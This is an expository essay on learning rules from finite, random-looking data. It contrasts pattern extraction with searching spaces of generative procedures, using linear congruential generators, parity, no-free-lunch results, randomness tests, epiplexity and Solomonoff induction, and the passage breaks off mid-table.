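# Learning a rule from finite data that look random: extracting patterns versus searching a fixed space of procedures

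## Two ways to get from examples to a rule

Inductive inference is reasoning from a limited number of examples to a rule that also covers other cases. A statistician who fits a curve to measurements does it, and so does a spam filter that learns from messages its users have already sorted. Machine learning is mostly the study of how to make computers do it well. The examples may be labelled cases or successive terms of a sequence. The aim is to predict correctly on cases that were not among the examples, which researchers call generalisation.

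The subject gets difficult when the examples look random. A short rule can produce data in which neither a person nor a standard statistical test finds much to hold on to. Take the sequence

1, 1326, 431, 340, 301, 1162, 1531, 1104, 921

and try to say which number comes next. The differences between neighbours (+1325, −895, −91, −39, +861 and so on) are no help, and no number occurs twice. Somebody patient will notice that odd and even numbers alternate, so the next one is probably even. That still leaves a great many even numbers.

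The next number is 550. The sequence comes from a linear congruential generator (LCG), one of the oldest methods by which computers make random-looking numbers. An LCG multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant c, divides by a modulus m and keeps only the remainder:

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m

Here the constants m = 2048, a = 293 and c = 1033, together with a starting value, or seed, of 1, determine every number the generator produces. For example, multiplying 921 by 293 gives 269,853, and adding 1033 gives 270,886. Dividing that by 2048 leaves a remainder of 550, which is the number that follows 921.

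*(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (Tao, Doshi and colleagues, 2025) uses these same three constants as an illustration. They meet the conditions of the Hull–Dobell theorem, under which an LCG runs through every number from 0 to m − 1 before it repeats any. The increment c must share no prime factor with m, and a − 1 must be divisible by every prime factor of m, and also by 4 if m is. Since m = 2048 is a power of 2, c = 1033 is odd and a − 1 = 292 is 4 × 73, the sequence above has the full period of 2048. Every value appears exactly once per cycle, so a table of frequencies over one cycle would be flat.

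### Measuring the data or searching a space

One way to predict the next number is pattern extraction, which means measuring regularities in the data, such as frequencies, correlations and repetitions, and predicting that they will continue. This yields little with only nine numbers. Each value has occurred once, so frequency gives no reason to prefer any candidate, and 921 had not appeared earlier, so there is no record of what tends to follow it. The alternation of odd and even cuts the candidates from 2048 to 1024, but a guess among those is right only about once in a thousand tries.

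The sequence repeats after 2048 numbers, so a learner can solve the problem crudely by storing the whole cycle and copying from it. Tao and colleagues, who trained transformers (the type of neural network behind current language models) on LCG sequences, divided their training data by whether copying was possible. A model can copy if the period is shorter than the stretch of numbers it receives at once, but with a longer period it has to work out the rule.

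The other way is to choose a space of generative procedures before looking at the data, then search that space for one that would have produced exactly these numbers. A generative procedure is a program or formula that produces the data once someone has supplied its settings. Suppose the learner chooses LCGs with modulus 2048. The multiplier can take 2047 values and the increment 2048, which makes about 4.2 million possible rules. The set of rules the learner may return is its hypothesis class. A consistent rule is one that reproduces every example so far, and this class contains exactly one that is consistent with the nine numbers. The first three numbers would have been enough to identify it, and there are much quicker ways to find it than trying all 4.2 million rules. It correctly predicts 550, and its predictions stay correct for as long as the generator runs.

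This search does not depend on whether the numbers look regular. It would find the rule just as easily for a sequence with no visible alternation and perfectly flat statistics, provided that the sequence came from an LCG with that modulus. If the numbers had come from dice, almost certainly no pair of settings would fit, and the learner would have nothing to predict with.

### Parity: a rule hidden in bit strings

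A companion problem to the sequence uses labeled examples. In k-parity, each example is a string of zeros and ones, and its label indicates whether the number of ones in k fixed positions is odd or even. The learner sees the strings and labels but isn't told which positions matter.

With five bits and k = 2, let the hidden positions be 2 and 5. Three examples might be:

| String | Bit 2 | Bit 5 | Label |
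|---|---|---|---|
| 10110 | 0 | 0 | even |
| 01100 | 1 | 0 | odd |
| 11011 | 1 | 1 | even |

A learner that knows k = 2 has ten candidate rules, one for each pair of positions out of five. The string 10110 with its label "even" eliminates six of them and leaves the pairs 1–3, 1–4, 3–4 and 2–5. The string 01100 then removes 1–4, and 11011 removes 1–3 and 3–4, which leaves only 2–5.

A natural way to look for the same rule by measurement is to count how often each position holds a one when the label is "odd". Over all 32 strings, every position does so half the time, hidden or not. Bit 2 does affect the label, but bit 5 reverses that effect in half the cases, so the average effect is zero. The connection is visible only when you look at positions 2 and 5 together. For larger k too, when all strings are equally likely, any group of fewer than k positions carries no information about the label.

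In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) write the label of a string x as (−1)^⟨s,x⟩, where s is a string with ones at the k hidden positions and zeros elsewhere, and ⟨s,x⟩ counts the ones that x has in the hidden positions. The label is +1 when this count is even and −1 when it is odd. The number of candidate rules is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n, which is about 17 trillion for ten positions out of a hundred. Singhal and colleagues remark that fitting low-order correlations gives a learner essentially no guidance towards the right rule.

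Their measurements support this. They gave 200 labelled examples of length 100 to XGBoost, a widely used program that builds decision trees by choosing, at each step, the split of the data that most improves the fit. It reached 83.6% accuracy at recognising palindromes, where local statistics carry some signal. On 10-parity, which has 17 trillion candidates, it reached 49.3%, which is about chance. It did no better on 3-parity, at 49.9%, even though choosing three positions out of a hundred gives only 161,700 candidates, few enough to check one by one. XGBoost fails there because no single split improves the fit, which leaves it no basis for choosing where to start.

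### Why the data never settle the matter alone

In both problems, the search ended with a single rule because the learner had excluded nearly every possible rule before seeing any data. Without that step, the examples would have implied nothing about unseen cases, which can be proved by counting alone.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state a "no free lunch" result for functions on finite sets. Suppose there are n possible inputs and v possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct output for s of the inputs. Each of the n − s remaining inputs can still have any of the v outputs, so vⁿ⁻ˢ functions agree with everything seen. Fixing the output for one unseen input leaves the others free, so vⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ of these functions give that output. This number is the same for every possible output, so the consistent functions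 divide evenly among the outputs.

Their example has 19 inputs and 19 outputs, both numbered 0 to 18. The learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. 19¹⁶ functions, roughly 288 quintillion, fit these observations, and each of the 19 possible answers is consistent with 19¹⁵ of them.

Nearly everybody will say 0, because the function seems obviously to be x. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits all three observations equally well. At each observed input one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes. At 0 the extra term is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so this function sends 0 to 9.

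Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another that fits the same data equally well is its inductive bias. One way to install a bias is to limit the learner to a formula with free settings, such as a straight line with adjustable slope and intercept. Ebtekar and colleagues compare several such classes, and it is instructive to work out which rules in each survive the three observations:

| Rules the learner may return (modulo 19) | Size of the class | Rules that fit | Answer at 0 |
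|---|---|---|---|
| any function | 19¹⁹ | 19¹⁶ | every value, equally often |
| cubics, all four coefficients free | 130,321 | 19 | every value, once each |
| straight lines | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| cubics that begin x³ − 4x², other two coefficients free | 361 | 1 | 9 |

Going from all functions to cubics eliminates almost all of them but leaves the answer at 0 completely undetermined. The two small classes each give a definite answer, but the answers differ. Learning theory gives a reason to prefer a small class, since a rule from one that fits the data will probably fit new data too, but both of these classes have 361 members, so size cannot decide between them. Ebtekar and colleagues admit that the last class was rigged after looking at the data, and ask what, apart from intuition, makes the straight lines any less arbitrary. The straight lines do well and the rigged class does badly if the true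 function is x, and the reverse is true if it is the cubic. Preferring low degree also fails as a general principle, because it does very badly on the function that rounds each number down to a multiple of ten, which anybody would call simple.

Fitting a formula with free settings, such as an LCG with unknown a and c, also shows that there is no sharp boundary between extracting patterns and searching procedures. A statistician who fits a straight line to a cloud of points is searching a space of lines, but she may treat the line only as a summary of a trend, without claiming that anything in the world computes it. The more seriously she takes the formula as an account of how the data came about, the closer she is to searching for the generative procedure.

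### Can experience supply the bias?

People try straight lines and short formulas because these have worked before. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success favours them next time only for a learner who already expects problems to resemble their predecessors, because the counting argument also applies to a series of learning problems. Each problem in the series has its own true function, and every possible function can be given a number. The series is then itself a function, from a position in the series to the number of the function that occurred there, and predicting the next problem means predicting that function at an unseen input. The earlier result therefore still holds, even if the learner sees the whole true function after every problem. However many problems have gone by, each function that could come next could follow equally many possible histories.

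Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. An infinite population of creatures lives in the 19-number world, and each creature has a fixed function. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures whose output equals the input survive. The inputs on the first three days are 4, 8 and 11. If the original population contained all functions in equal shares, the survivors will do no better than chance on day four. Their answers to any new input are spread evenly over all 19 numbers, so 18 out of 19 die. Selection improves the survivors' prospects only if the original mix was already skewed in a helpful direction. Ebtekar and colleagues think that in real chemistry it would have been, because some simple functions arise there far more often than others.

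Gordon and Desjardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, had described the same regress as an engineering matter. In their scheme, a learner searches a space of hypotheses, a system that adjusts its own bias searches a space of biases, and a space of meta-biases above that governs the adjusting. They knew of no system with more than three such tiers, and they observed that a system that shifts its bias is, as a whole, just one more bias. The tiers make the system easier to build and repair, but it still has to start with some bias.

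This argument does not show that all learning methods are equally good, though some have concluded that it does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of a man who predicts each morning whether his oatmeal will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three, two errors in three, and three errors in one, so its average accuracy over the eight histories is one half. But this average weights every history equally, which treats each breakfast as the toss of a fair coin. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and nobody has given a reason to assume it.

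Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that real problems are far from a uniform draw from all possible ones. Real problems disproportionately produce data with a short description, and they argue that neural networks also favor short descriptions. Ebtekar and colleagues also take it as an empirical fact that living things and machines often learn well. They claim that a learner that beats chance relies on something it did not get from the data. This claim is narrower than "all methods are equal", and it holds despite both objections. Whether the learner should rely on a preference for short programs is a question about how to choose the space.

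### The bias inside pattern extraction

Pattern extraction faces the same difficulty, because measuring the regularities in the data does not settle which of them to rely on. Gordon and Desjardins give the example of a learner that must find out which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. Colour and shape both predict stability perfectly in these data. A learner that attends to colour first will expect a small blue sphere to stay put, while one that attends to shape first will expect it to roll. The two regularities are equally strong, so the learner needs something other than measurement to choose between them. Similarly, the nine numbers of the LCG sequence do not guarantee that the alternation of odd and even will continue, so a learner who bets on an even number is assuming that regularities persist.

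Sterkenburg and Grünwald distinguish learning methods by what they take as input. A data-only method maps examples straight to predictions, so its bias is built in and the whole method needs to be justified. A model-dependent method also takes an explicit hypothesis class. The user states the bias for each problem by choosing that class, and the method only needs to do as well as possible relative to it. Counting frequencies and predicting the most common continuation is data-only, while searching the LCGs with modulus 2048 is model-dependent.

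A bias can also guide learning without excluding any rules. Gordon and Desjardins distinguish representational bias, which fixes the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which fixes the order in which it tries them. A preference for simple rules is procedural because the learner can still use complicated rules but tries them last. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) similarly distinguishes restriction biases, which put hard limits on the hypothesis space, from soft biases, which keep the space wide and rank the solutions in it. The paper recommends soft biases because a hard limit may exclude the true solution.

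According to *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025), a traditional scientific model's bias lies in its explicit formula, while a neural network's lies in its architecture. A large network can represent so many functions that knowing the limits of its hypothesis class does little to predict which one it will learn. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution to a dispute over language models and linguistics, says that soft constraints within the hypothesis class matter more to such a network's bias than its outer limits do, and that this surprised even specialists in statistical learning. Researchers can't read this kind of bias off a specification, so they have to infer it from what the network does with data.

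This matters in practice when the bias is wrong. Someone who searches the LCGs with modulus 2048 and finds that none fits has learned that the assumption was false. A frequency table gives a prediction whatever the source of the numbers, so its user discovers the mistake only when the predictions fail. But writing the space down does not protect the learner if the space is too large for the data. Whatever outputs the learner had observed at 4, 8 and 11, exactly 19 cubics would have fitted them.

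## Testing whether the data hold any regularity

A learner who has not yet settled on a space of procedures can at least check whether there is anything to find. In the running sequence there is, and it shows as soon as someone writes the numbers in binary. Each number up to 2047 takes eleven binary digits, or bits. Here are four of the eleven:

| | 1 | 1326 | 431 | 340 | 301 | 1162 | 1531 | 1104 | 921 |
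|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest digit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second-lowest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third-lowest | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The lowest digit alternates, which is the same alternation of odd and even. The second-lowest repeats after four numbers, and together the two digits run 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1. The third-lowest has period 8, so its second cycle starts only at the ninth number. Someone who trusted all three patterns would expect the next number to have a remainder of 6 when divided by 8, as 550 does, and would have 256 candidates instead of 2048. The highest digit has a period of 2048, so its repetition cannot be seen in nine numbers.

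In any full-period LCG whose modulus m is a power of 2, the k-th lowest binary digit has period 2ᵏ. The lowest k digits of a number are its remainder on division by 2ᵏ. Since 2ᵏ divides m, reducing a number modulo m only subtracts multiples of 2ᵏ and doesn't change those digits. The lowest k digits of the next number therefore depend only on the lowest k digits of the current one, and they form a smaller LCG with modulus 2ᵏ. This smaller LCG also meets the Hull–Dobell conditions, so it goes through all 2ᵏ values before repeating. After 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps, the lowest k − 1 digits have returned to their starting values but the full set of k digits has not, so the k-th digit must have flipped. This is why the third-lowest digit is 0, 1, 1, 1 and then 1, 0, 0, 0.

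Programmers hide these short periods by printing only the high digits. If the running generator printed only its top three, the output would be 0, 5, 1, 1, 1, 4, 5, 4, 3. The lowest digit printed would be the ninth, which repeats every 512 numbers. Dropping digits does not remove every regularity, though. O'Neill (2014), in *PCG*, recounts Marsaglia's result that if successive outputs of an LCG are used as coordinates of points in n-dimensional space, all the points lie on at most (n!·m)^(1/n) parallel planes, whatever the multiplier. For triples with m = 2048, that is 23 planes.

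### What test batteries do

A test battery is a program that checks for many such regularities in turn. Each test uses the generator's numbers in a task whose outcome under pure chance can be calculated, then computes how often chance alone would give a result at least as unusual as the one observed. Scientists usually hope this probability, the p-value, will be tiny, but the designer of a generator hopes it won't be.

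One test looks for repeated values. In a room of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday. By the same reasoning, 54 random draws from 2048 values will more likely than not contain a repeat, and 200 draws without one happen less than once in ten thousand tries. The generator in the running example produces no repeat in its first 2048 numbers, so it fails this test early. Its perfectly even frequencies, which might seem a sign of quality, are evidence that the numbers are not random draws.

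Any generator that produces every value equally often over a full cycle has the same problem, because it has fewer and fewer values left to produce towards the end of the cycle. O'Neill used this to estimate how well an ideal generator could do on BigCrush, which takes about six hours to run and is the most demanding test battery in the TestU01 suite. She measured a generator's size by its bits of state, the information it stores between one number and the next. The running example has 11 bits, and she calculated that even an ideal generator can fail BigCrush with fewer than 36.

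She then shrank real generators until they failed. Her own PCG family ("permuted congruential generators") runs an ordinary LCG and scrambles its state before printing, using the high digits, which are the least regular, to decide how to scramble the rest. These are the smallest sizes at which she reports a pass:

| Generator | What it prints | Bits of state needed |
|---|---|---|
| LCG | the high digits | 88 |
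| PCG-RS | a window of digits, whose position the top digits choose | 58 |
| PCG-RR | a block of digits, rotated by an amount the top digits choose | 53 |
| PCG-RXS-M-XS | the result of several scrambling steps in a row | 36 |
| Ideal generator | (calculated) | 36 |

O'Neill's 88-bit figure for the LCG applies only if the low-order digits are dropped. The table also shows that passing the tests is little evidence that a generator is hard to predict. PCG-RXS-M-XS does as well as her model says any generator can, yet she lists its standard versions among the easily predicted ones. Their output has as many digits as their internal state, and the scrambling is reversible, so an observer who knows the procedure and its constants can work out the whole state from one output.

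A failure depends just as much on which tests are in the battery. The Mersenne Twister, a very widely used generator with impressive mathematical credentials, fails TestU01's linear complexity test in under five seconds, with fewer than 75,000 numbers. The PCG project's website reports that the PCG generators also pass PractRand, the closest competitor to TestU01, but Vigna finds major statistical flaws in some of them in *The Wrap–Up on PCG Generators*. A reply on the PCG site says that the correlation he observed occurs only between two generators whose starting states differ in a single bit, which proper seeding would practically never produce.

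The most common tests miss hidden parity rules. University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 3* (2026) describes a source of eight-digit strings in which digits 2, 3 and 6 always contain an even number of ones. As with the five-bit strings earlier, counting ones in single positions does not reveal the rule, and here counting pairs does not help either. Such counts can also suggest a false pattern. In the first 20 strings, digit 8 was a one only 30% of the time, a chance imbalance that disappeared when the lecturer drew 200 more.

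If digit 6 is the label, this source is a case of 2-parity with hidden positions 2 and 3. Checking digits 2, 3 and 6 together reveals the pattern, since 20 truly random strings would all pass the check only about one time in a million. The University of Ottawa notes state that whenever any test can tell a source from pure chance, some parity can too, though perhaps by a very small margin. But a string of n digits has 2ⁿ parities, and this result does not identify which one to check. When a parity holds without exception, algebra can find it without trying them all, but a little noise in the digits makes that method fail.

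### Random because nothing shorter produces it

Compressing a file tests for many kinds of regularity at once. A program such as zip shortens a file by exploiting repeated stretches and symbols that occur more often than others, so a file that shrinks must have had some regularity. The ideal test would allow every possible compression method. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and stops. It depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the string.

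The nine numbers of the running sequence take 99 bits to write out. The multiplier, increment and seed take 33, but a program that generates the numbers must also contain the formula and the modulus, so it may be no shorter than the nine numbers themselves. The whole cycle of 2048 numbers takes 22,528 bits, and the same short program generates all of it. Zip will not find that program, because it does not try different multipliers and increments.

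A counting argument proves that few strings can be shortened much. It uses self-delimiting programs, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The results of endless fair coin tosses begin with a particular program of length L with probability 2⁻ᴸ. They can begin with at most one program, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Each program of at most n − c bits contributes at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᶜ⁾ to that sum, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ such programs. Each outputs at most one string, and there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so at most a fraction 2⁻ᶜ of them can be shortened by c bits or more. The fraction is in fact strictly smaller, because longer programs also contribute to the sum.

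The number of bits a compression method saves can serve as a test statistic, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. If a method fixed in advance shortens a string by 20 bits, chance would produce such a string less than once in a million tries.

Finding a short program for a string proves that the string has structure, but failing to find one does not prove that it lacks it. Chaitin showed in 1974 that every formal system of mathematics has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string's shortest program is longer than L bits, although this is true of nearly all long strings. Finzi and colleagues say L is typically no more than a few thousand bits. So no one can prove that a megabyte of apparent noise has no short description.

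### Random because it passes every test

Another approach is to call a sequence random if it passes every statistical test. Taken literally, this leaves no random sequences, because for every sequence there is a test that rejects only that one. Martin-Löf solved the problem in 1966 by admitting only tests that a computer could carry out. An infinite sequence passes all of these tests, and so is random in his sense, if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n, the first n digits have complexity of at least n − c. This means that no program can shorten the first n digits by more than c digits. A gambler with a computable strategy therefore cannot get rich by betting on the digits of such a sequence.

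By this standard no program can output a random sequence. The digits of π fail, and so does the output of every LCG, however large. The standard is correct but incomplete, because a learner also has to ask whether anyone could tell in a reasonable time that a sequence is not random.

### Random because nobody can afford the test that exposes it

Cryptographers count only tests that run in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. A pseudorandom generator G turns a random seed of ℓ bits into a longer output of n bits, in such a way that for every polynomial-time test D the difference

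|Pr[D accepts G(seed)] − Pr[D accepts a truly random string]|

is negligible. "Negligible" means that it shrinks faster than 1/ℓ, 1/ℓ², 1/ℓ³ and every further power as the seed gets longer. Whoever designs D knows how G works, and lacks only the seed.

With unlimited computation, some test can always distinguish a generator's output from random strings. The University of Ottawa notes illustrate this with a generator that turns three bits into four, so it produces at most eight of the sixteen possible strings. A test that accepts only those outputs will accept everything the generator produces and at most half of all four-bit strings. With a 1,024-bit seed, the output still has structure, but the same test would have to search a list of 2¹⁰²⁴ entries, which is infeasible.

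Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They would not exist if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve (P = NP), which most computer scientists doubt. Their existence depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.

The important result for a learner is Yao's 1982 proof that a generator's output passes all polynomial-time tests exactly when no polynomial-time method can predict its next bit noticeably better than chance. The easy direction to see is that predictable output fails some test. If a method predicts the tenth bit from the first nine with 60% accuracy, checking its prediction is such a test, because the method would be right only half the time on truly random bits.

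Conversely, a test can be turned into a predictor. Suppose a test D accepts generator outputs more often than random strings, by a margin ε. Take n + 1 strings, where the first is all coin tosses and each later string takes one more of its opening bits from the generator, until the last is all generator output. D's acceptance rate rises by ε over these n steps, so at some step it rises by at least ε/n. Only one bit changes at that step, from a coin toss to the generator's true bit. To predict that bit, the predictor takes the true bits before it, guesses the bit at random, fills the remaining positions with coin tosses and runs D. It keeps the guess if D accepts and reverses it otherwise. The prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + ε/n.

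So a learner with limited time cannot predict the next bit of data that pass every feasible test, even if it knows the procedure and lacks only the seed. LCGs do not meet this standard. O'Neill cites a result by Frieze and colleagues that an observer can recover the low-order digits an LCG drops. An LCG with 88 bits of state passes BigCrush but is therefore not pseudorandom in the cryptographers' sense.

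### How much there is to learn within a time limit

A pass or a fail says little about how much structure the data hold. Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of this, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Suppose someone wants to transmit data X of n bits as briefly as possible. She first sends a program P that assigns a probability to every possible string, and then sends the data in a code based on those probabilities. In such a code a string x costs log₂ 1/P(x) bits, so likely strings are cheap. P has to do its work within a time limit T. Among the programs that manage this, the best one, P*, is the one that minimises

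|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E is the average over the possible data. The length of P* is the epiplexity, the structure that an observer with this time limit can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to that observer. A string that merely alternates 0 and 1 scores low on both. Coin tosses have an entropy of about n and almost no epiplexity, since the best model just says that all strings are equally likely.

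Pseudorandom output gets the same score as coin tosses. If no polynomial-time test can distinguish the two with an advantage of more than ε, the output's entropy for a polynomial-time observer lies between n − 2 − nε and n plus a constant, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. In Shannon's older theory, by contrast, the output contains only the seed's ℓ bits of randomness, and its Kolmogorov complexity, another older measure, is also at most about ℓ. The generator's program is short and fast, but it doesn't help as a model, because computing the probability of a given string would require determining whether some seed produces it.

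The proof turns a good model into a test. A string counts as high-probability if the model assigns it a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾, which is 2ᵗ times its probability under the uniform distribution. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, and a random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. If the generator's outputs were high-probability strings noticeably more often, checking for such strings would distinguish the outputs from random strings, which by assumption no fast test can do.

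Nobody can search all programs for the best one, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities by training neural networks. A network's loss on an example is the number of bits it would need to encode that example with its current predictions. The simpler estimate of epiplexity is

Σ (log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ))

where Zᵢ is the i-th training example, Pᵢ the network just before it trains on that example, and P_M the network at the end. On a graph of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. Random data leave the curve flat, and very simple data make it drop at once, so both enclose little area. A long, slow fall encloses a lot. The final loss, scaled up to the size of the dataset, estimates the time-bounded entropy.

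This estimate rests partly on a heuristic argument. A stricter method trains a second network, the student, on samples from the first and adds up how far their predictions diverge at each step. It is usually two to ten times slower and gives values several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets by amount of structure in mostly the same order.

Finzi and colleagues tried the measure on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values 0 or 1, and a rule that sets every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. The networks received random rows of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later, with 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

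| Rule | New value of a cell | Loss during training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | the opposite of its left neighbour | drops fast, then levels off | low | low |
| 30 | its left neighbour, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | no progress | maximal | none |
| 54 | its old value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | falls slowly and keeps falling | medium | high |

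Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps only shift the row by 48 cells. The other two rules are no longer than rule 15, but they are harder because of what applying them repeatedly does to the row.

In another experiment, the networks had to predict four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss eventually settled at h bits, the lowest possible value, but the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network were in effect trying all 2ʰ ways to fill in the missing cells. Epiplexity rose with the number of hidden cells, so the networks learned procedures that were not part of the process that generated the data.

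The amount of structure also depends on how much compute is available. With rule 54, epiplexity rose with compute for networks that predicted the final row directly, probably because they were learning which moving shapes occur and how they collide. Beyond a certain amount of compute, a network that worked through the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think this network had learned to apply the rule itself, which can be stated very briefly.

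The result for rule 30 should therefore be interpreted with caution. Finzi and colleagues describe its output as intractable to predict with limited computation, which may be true for a network that must produce the final row in one go. But the network is given the starting row, and applying the rule 48 times to 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates. A short, fast program can therefore predict the data perfectly, but training did not find it. A learner that searched only the 256 elementary rules could run all of them for up to 100 steps in about 1.6 million cell updates, and would almost certainly identify rule 30 from a single pair of starting and final rows.

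## Choosing the space of candidate rules

Searching the 256 elementary rules would find rule 30 quickly because that space is small and contains it. A learner has to choose the space before the search, usually without knowing what produced the data. A larger space is less likely to omit the true rule, but it also contains more wrong rules that fit the data.

### One formula with unknown settings

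The narrowest option is to fix a formula and leave only its parameters open, as in the search of linear congruential generators (LCGs) with modulus 2048. This assumes the learner already knows everything about how the data are generated except two numbers. If so, a handful of examples is enough, and the answer is easy to read.

Suppose it is nearly true. A generator uses the familiar multiplier 293 and increment 1033, but its modulus is 2000. Starting from 1, it produces 1, 1326, 1551, 1476. The learner, who still assumes 2048, subtracts neighbouring numbers to get rid of the unknown increment. The first two differences are 1325 and 225, so the multiplier must satisfy

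1325·a ≡ 225 (mod 2048)

where ≡ means that both sides leave the same remainder on division by 2048. The only solution is a = 773, and the increment is then 553. This rule reproduces the first three numbers perfectly, but it predicts 1396 as the fourth, and the generator produces 1476. No other settings fit the first three numbers, so no consistent rule is left.

The perfect fit to three numbers was no evidence for the formula, because some LCG with modulus 2048 fits any three numbers whose first difference is odd and whose next difference is not zero. The fourth number is the first real test, and an unrelated number would pass it about once in 2048 tries. A failure shows that the formula was wrong or that somebody miscopied a number, but it doesn't show what to try next.

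### A small purpose-built language

A more flexible learner can supply parts and let the search assemble formulas from them. Imagine a language with 16 symbols: the ten digits, x for the last number, y for the one before it, +, ×, mod and a separator. Each operation comes after the numbers it applies to. The rule of the running generator is then

x 293 × 1033 + 2048 mod

The spaces are only for legibility, so this is 15 symbols, or 60 bits at four bits per symbol. Writing 2000 in place of 2048 takes no extra symbols, so this space would have contained the rule that the narrower search missed. The space is also much larger, with about a quintillion strings of 15 symbols, though most are not proper formulas.

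The assumption is now that the true rule is a short combination of the supplied parts, and a designer who knows the subject can choose the parts well. A bad choice can make a simple rule very long. Take a language for bit strings that includes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A parity rule over eight positions mentions each position once. If the designer supplied only "and", "or" and "not", the exclusive or of A and B has to become

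(A and not B) or (not A and B)

which mentions A and B twice each. Every doubling of the number of positions therefore quadruples the number of mentions, from 4 for two positions to 16 for four and 64 for eight. Both languages can express exactly the same rules, but a learner that tries short formulas first will reach this one far sooner in the language with exclusive or.

The formula grows because this language cannot define exclusive-or once and reuse it. A language with definitions, loops and memory allows this reuse and can express any program.

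### All programs up to a given length

A learner with such a language can admit every program of at most L bits. This requires no knowledge of the subject and assumes only that some program within the limit produces the data. But L is hard to choose. If it is too small, the space omits the true rule. If it is somewhat larger than the length of the data, the space includes programs that print the data and then continue arbitrarily. The nine numbers of the running sequence take 99 bits, so a somewhat larger limit admits a program that prints them followed by 550, another that prints them followed by 551, and so on, all consistent with the data.

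Even a rule with a short formula can be flexible enough to fit any finite data. Champernowne's number, 0.123456789101112…, is made by writing the whole numbers in order after the decimal point. The rule "the digits of Champernowne's number from position p" has only one setting, p, and takes only a few lines to program. With the right p, it fits any finite string of digits, because every such string is a whole number or becomes one with a 1 in front.

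Written without gaps, the nine numbers form the 29-digit number

11326431340301116215311104921

and the count reaches it eventually. Numbers of up to 28 digits fill about 2.79 × 10²⁹ places, and the 29-digit numbers that come before this one fill another 0.38 × 10²⁹. So p is about 3.17 × 10²⁹, which has 30 digits, one more than the string it is supposed to explain. The string may also occur earlier, across the join between two neighbouring numbers, but this rarely saves much. Fewer than 10²⁶ positions have 26 digits or fewer, so at most one 29-digit string in a thousand can start at one of them.

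The rule also predicts badly. At this p, the next whole number follows, so the digits after 921 are 11326, not 550. The learner can then switch to a p where 550 does come next, but it could equally have found one for 551. Every possible observation is consistent with some rule in this space, so finding a consistent rule is no evidence that it is right. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to a particular book there would be as complex as its text.

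If the settings count as part of the rule, the rule that uses p gets longer as the data grow. Stating p takes 98 bits for the nine numbers, while the LCG's multiplier, increment and seed take 33. For the full cycle of 2048 numbers, p has about 7,000 digits, and the LCG's settings still take 33 bits.

### All programs, weighted by length

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a learner that needs no cut-off. It keeps every self-delimiting program and gives each program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, which is the probability of generating it by fair coin tosses. The weights therefore again add up to at most 1. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous a few years later.

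The learner predicts by combining the candidates. Let νᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to the string x, and wᵢ its starting weight. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ·νᵢ(x)

and it predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. In effect, each predictor's weight shrinks according to how little probability it gave to what happened. In Solomonoff's case, ξ(x) is the probability that a universal machine, one that can run any program, produces output beginning with x when its own program consists of coin tosses.

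A mixture of only three predictors shows how this works. The data are the lowest binary digits of the running sequence, 101010101.

| Predictor | Starting weight | Probability it gave the data | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/512 | 1/1024 |
| Always 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 in turn | 1/16 | 1 | 64/1024 |

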